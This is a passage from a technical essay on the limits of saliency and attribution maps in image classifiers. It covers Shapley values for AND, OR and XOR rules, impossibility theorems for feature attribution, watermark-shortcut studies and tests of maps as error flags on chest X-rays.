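where $R$ is the network's attention rollout map and $G$ the human map. The first term keeps the final class token $t$ close to that of the original network, $t_0$. The tuned network's maps matched human attention better on all five measures, and better than those of a control network trained with the human maps shuffled between photographs. Its accuracy did not change. The same approach failed on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

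The tuned transformer also acquired a slight preference for small objects, which people have and the original network lacked. Knights argues that this reversal shows a real change in the network, not just imitation. But the human maps already contain the preference, so a network would acquire it just by imitating them.

The objective is also uncomfortably similar to the one that Wiegreffe and Pinter used to train their adversary, which had to give the same answers as another model while attending differently. Knights trained the network to keep its final representation while changing its map. Suppose one attention layer gives a husky a weight of 0.2 and the snow 0.8, and their values are 1 and 4, so they contribute 0.2 and 3.2 to the output. Training could swap the weights and change the values to 0.25 and 16. The map would then highlight the dog, but the contributions would not change. Knights'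 procedure could change the values as well as the weights, and rollout ignores the values.

The harmonizer is less open to this objection because it changes a gradient map rather than a map of attention weights. If the gradient map moves to the dog, the network has become more sensitive to the dog, at least for images close to that picture. Knights may also have changed what the transformer uses, but he reports no deletion or insertion test that would show it. One direct test would be to replace the snow with grass in photographs of huskies and run both the original and the tuned network on them. If the tuned network's confidence fell as far as the original's, the training would have changed the map but not the reliance on snow.

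## What an accurate map leaves unexplained

Suppose a map passes every test, so that each number on it is correct. It can still leave open why the system responded as it did, for a simple reason:

1. A map gives one number for each location.
2. Different computations can give the same numbers for the same input.
3. So the numbers do not determine which computation took place.

As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, every explanation leaves something out. The omission matters only if different computations that produce the same map would behave differently in some way that people care about.

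### Equal saliency from different features

Under the maximum rule, a bar with a unique colour and a bar with a unique tilt can be equally salient, for example if each evokes 20 spikes per second against a background of 8. If the two bars occupy the same place in two otherwise similar displays, the saliency maps are identical. Someone with only the maps could predict where the eyes would go, but not whether they would land on a red bar or a tilted one.

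The difference matters when someone changes the display. Repainting the red bar to match its neighbours should remove its saliency, whereas the tilted bar would remain at least as salient as before if it were painted a new colour.

Losing the feature information doesn't affect predictions of the next eye movement, because the colliculus is hypothesised to ignore features too, but it matters for explaining why the place was salient and for recognising what is there.

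### AND, OR and XOR

The same thing happens in very small networks. Suppose a network checks a picture for a beak and a tail, and the picture contains both. The table compares five rules the network might follow. The last column gives each part's Shapley value, which is its average effect over the two orders in which the parts can be added.

| Rule | Output with both | Output with one | Shapley value of each part |
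|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half a point for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XOR (needs exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under AND, the part that comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, while under OR the reverse is true. Under both rules, each part averages 0.5 over the two orders. The first three rules therefore have the same map, which is correct for all of them but doesn't show what the network would do if the tail were hidden. The XOR map is blank, as if the network ignored the picture, although hiding either part would change its output.

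Occlusion distinguishes AND from OR, but it gives OR the same blank map as a network that always outputs 1. When an input has ten parts that can each be present or absent, the network has an output for each of the 1,024 combinations, but the map has only ten numbers.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested 14 attribution methods on data of this kind. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on problems whose answers were determined by AND, OR and XOR gates, and added inputs that never affected the answer. Their main results include only networks that got every test case right. A good map should then rank the inputs needed for the answer above all the irrelevant ones.

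No method consistently ranked every needed input above the irrelevant ones. Integrated gradients did best, but it still ranked at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in 26% of cases. The figure was 46% for Grad-CAM, 48% for attention weights and 53% for one version of LRP. Data with XOR gates were generally the hardest. Some of these failures are due to inaccurate maps, because an irrelevant input should never outrank a needed one under AND. With XOR, however, even exact values can leave needed inputs level with irrelevant ones, as in the table.

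Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that XOR is rare in practice. An object in a photograph is usually a combination of parts (AND) that can appear in various forms and places (OR), which may be why maps often seem to work. That is plausible, but AND and OR have the same map in the example above.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, that some popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing when used to answer certain questions about how a model behaves. This holds if the model could be any member of a rich enough class, such as neural networks.

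The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

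Take a bank's model that scores loan applications. Measure income $t$ on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1, and compare two possible models:

$$f_A(t) = t, \qquad f_B(t) = \begin{cases} 2t & t \le 0.75 \\ 1.5 - 2(t - 0.75) & t > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so the attribution must be 1 in both cases by completeness. But a small pay rise would increase the applicant's score under $f_A$ and reduce it under $f_B$. If other inputs are added, each with its own function, the attribution for income is still 1 by linearity.

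To state the theorem formally, let $H_1$ contain the models that behave in one way near the input $x$ (the score rises with income, say) and $H_0$ those that behave in another. A test $h$ receives only the attributions and returns the probability of answering "$H_1$". Its worst-case success rates on the two groups are

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,x)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big(1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big)$$

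and the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) + \mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1$$

The proof works like the loan example. The baseline has to include inputs away from $x$, and the model class has to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near $x$ does not fix its behaviour elsewhere. One can then adjust a model far from $x$ until its attributions match those of a model from the other group. The test must treat the two models alike, so if it answers "$H_1$" with probability $p$, its success rates on the two groups cannot exceed $p$ and $1-p$. A biased coin that comes up "$H_1$" 30% of the time already achieves 0.3 and 0.7.

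Integrated gradients meets both of the theorem's requirements, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a conflict between reasonable requirements. The problem is that meeting them does not make the attributions informative about the question. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attributions may still work well on the networks that training usually produces. Showing that they do requires separate evidence, because the map looks the same either way.

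Some questions can still be answered despite the theorem. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the attribution reveals it. The plain gradient, which is not a complete method, gives the answer to the loan question for a small enough change, with 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$. One can also skip attribution and run the model many times on altered inputs.

If a watermark and a caption always appear together, equally accurate networks can rely on either. A faithful ranking of features would put the watermark first for one network and the caption first for another, so it would not be stable under retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

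### Whether a classifier relies on a watermark

Engineers often have a narrower question than how the network computes its answer, such as whether it relies on something it should ignore. A map with one number per location might be enough to answer that.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a planted shortcut. One network learns from pictures with a marker in the corner, and another learns from pictures without it. The first network is 98% accurate when the marker is present and 63% when it is absent. On marked pictures, its gradient map peaks at the marker 96% of the time and its Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. The other network's maps rarely peak there. On unmarked pictures, the first network's Grad-CAM map still peaks in that corner 92% of the time, and its gradient map 56% of the time.

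The best-known real case is a network that told horses from other objects partly by a photographer's watermark, which LRP maps highlighted. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such maps would highlight a watermark even if the network didn't rely on it. Networks were trained to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none.

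The watermark helped identify dogs in training only for the first group of networks. Those networks did use it, since they became much less accurate when it no longer went with dogs. Yet the maps for all three groups gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training or merely common explained only 2 or 3%. The maps for networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance.

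This does not contradict the textbook's result, because Clark and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor the plain gradient. Several of the methods they tested depend heavily on pixel values. When they retrained the networks on the same pictures with dark stored as 1 and bright as 0, gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it.

Some of the maps may also have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when most of the dog images had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. An engineer checking whether the network had learned a shortcut would still get a false alarm, because the map shows what influenced the output, and a watermark can influence it even if the network never learned to use it as a shortcut.

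### What people notice with maps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already found such false alarms on X-rays of hands. They pasted a hospital tag onto the images of one age group, so that some networks learned to rely on it. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Depending on the method, maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not. When the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight, no method detected it reliably.

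They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the classifiers were faulty because they relied on a planted shortcut. People who saw only a faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. A sound classifier shown with maps got 4. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user names.

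So maps seem to help most when people already know what to look for. But doctors in a hospital would more often have to notice that something is wrong with a single diagnosis. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes a skin-lesion classifier whose maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. The paper concludes that a map centred on an irrelevant area could warn doctors to ignore the prediction, but a map centred on the lesion does not prove that the classifier is sound.

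Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested an automatic version of this idea. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two in Vietnam. For each finding a network reported, they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest. They calculated how often a correct report had a more concentrated map than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

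At the first hospital, the result was 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold, did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. In Vietnam, the convolutional network's maps were somewhat informative (0.62), but the detector fitted at the first hospital had learned to associate concentrated maps with errors, so adding the maps made it worse.

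The maps were not independent of the networks. They changed completely when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layers. In some convolutional networks, in fact, the class activation map is too closely tied to the score to serve as a second opinion. Such a network averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and then applies the class weights $w^c_k$, so its score is

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

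where $b^c$ is a constant and $M^c$ is the map. The score is just the map's average plus a constant. A doctor who treats a strong map as confirmation of a high score is counting the same evidence twice.

Concentration on the chest is a coarse measure, though. Nearly all the convolutional network's maps favoured the chest, whether the report was right or wrong. The maps also often mark the wrong part of a lung when the finding is real, so a radiologist who notices a misplaced mark can't safely conclude that the report is wrong. On a set of findings that radiologists also located, the map's peak fell in the right place 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the radiologists. People also may not act on what they see. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

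### Questions that a map fits

Elisha and colleagues classify the questions people use a map to answer by two distinctions. The first is between pointwise questions, which are about one answer, and contrastive questions, which compare it with an alternative. The second is whether the question concerns a single class or a group of classes.

| | Class | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
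| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why dog and not cat? |

A map can fit any of these questions if the method explains the matching score. Suppose the face in a photograph contributes 3 to a model's husky score and 3 to its shih-tzu score, while the fur contributes 2 and −1. The map for the husky score peaks on the face. The contrastive question, why the model chose husky rather than shih-tzu, calls for a map of the difference between the two scores, to which the face contributes 0 and the fur contributes 3. Someone who asked that question but got the map for the husky score alone would wrongly conclude that the model chose husky over shih-tzu because of the face.

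Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to these questions and tested the maps by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels. For a contrastive map, they measured the change in the gap between the two classes. Iterated integrated attributions, a method some of the same researchers had developed, did best on all four measures. Scores were higher for groups than for single classes, which they take to mean that groups are easier to explain. But the measures use different formulas, so the scores are hard to compare.

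All four questions are about which parts of a picture favoured an answer. They do not cover whether the network would still answer "husky" without the snow, or whether the snow matters only when the fur is hard to see. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians regarded explanations as a way to justify their decisions. Justifying a decision requires knowing whether the network's evidence is medically sound, which none of these maps can show.

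### Features, interactions and interventions

An accurate map doesn't show which feature the system detected at each place. For V1, the missing information is the tuning of the neurons that responded most. For networks, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) links each heat map to a single neuron, and the map shows where that neuron responded. Online workers helped to establish what it responded to by judging whether the feature was part of the object, a separate object or background. If most of them chose separate object or background, the researchers counted the feature as spurious.

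The interactions between features are also missing. For the beak and the tail, one extra number measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for XOR, and 0 for the rule that gives half a point for each part. Together with the Shapley values and the output for an empty picture, it determines the whole table. With more inputs, pairwise interactions are not always enough, because an XOR of several inputs depends on all of them at once.

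Schwenke and Atzmueller tried to reproduce their networks' answers from average attribution scores, calculated either for each input value alone or for each pair of values. Pairs worked better for all 14 methods. For attention weights, the share of answers reproduced rose from 60% to 76%. For most methods, the pair scores were just the single scores grouped by which values occurred together, so keeping track of combinations was enough to help.

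An account of features and interactions is a hypothesis until someone changes them and observes the result. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test, rather than maps, to decide which of their networks relied on a shortcut. They took images that a network had not assigned to a certain class, added the tag, and counted how often the network's answer changed to that class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10%. The test shows directly whether a network relies on a watermark, but only for a watermark that someone has thought of.

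Changing the input cannot distinguish networks that give the same output for every input. Two networks might both compute AND, reporting a bird only when the input contains both a beak and a tail. One might use a single unit that responds to the two together, while the other adds the signals of a beak unit and a tail unit and applies a threshold. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene inside the networks, as in the experiments that delete a feature to redirect an attention head. Switching off the beak unit would stop the second network from recognising any bird, but the first network has no beak unit to switch off.
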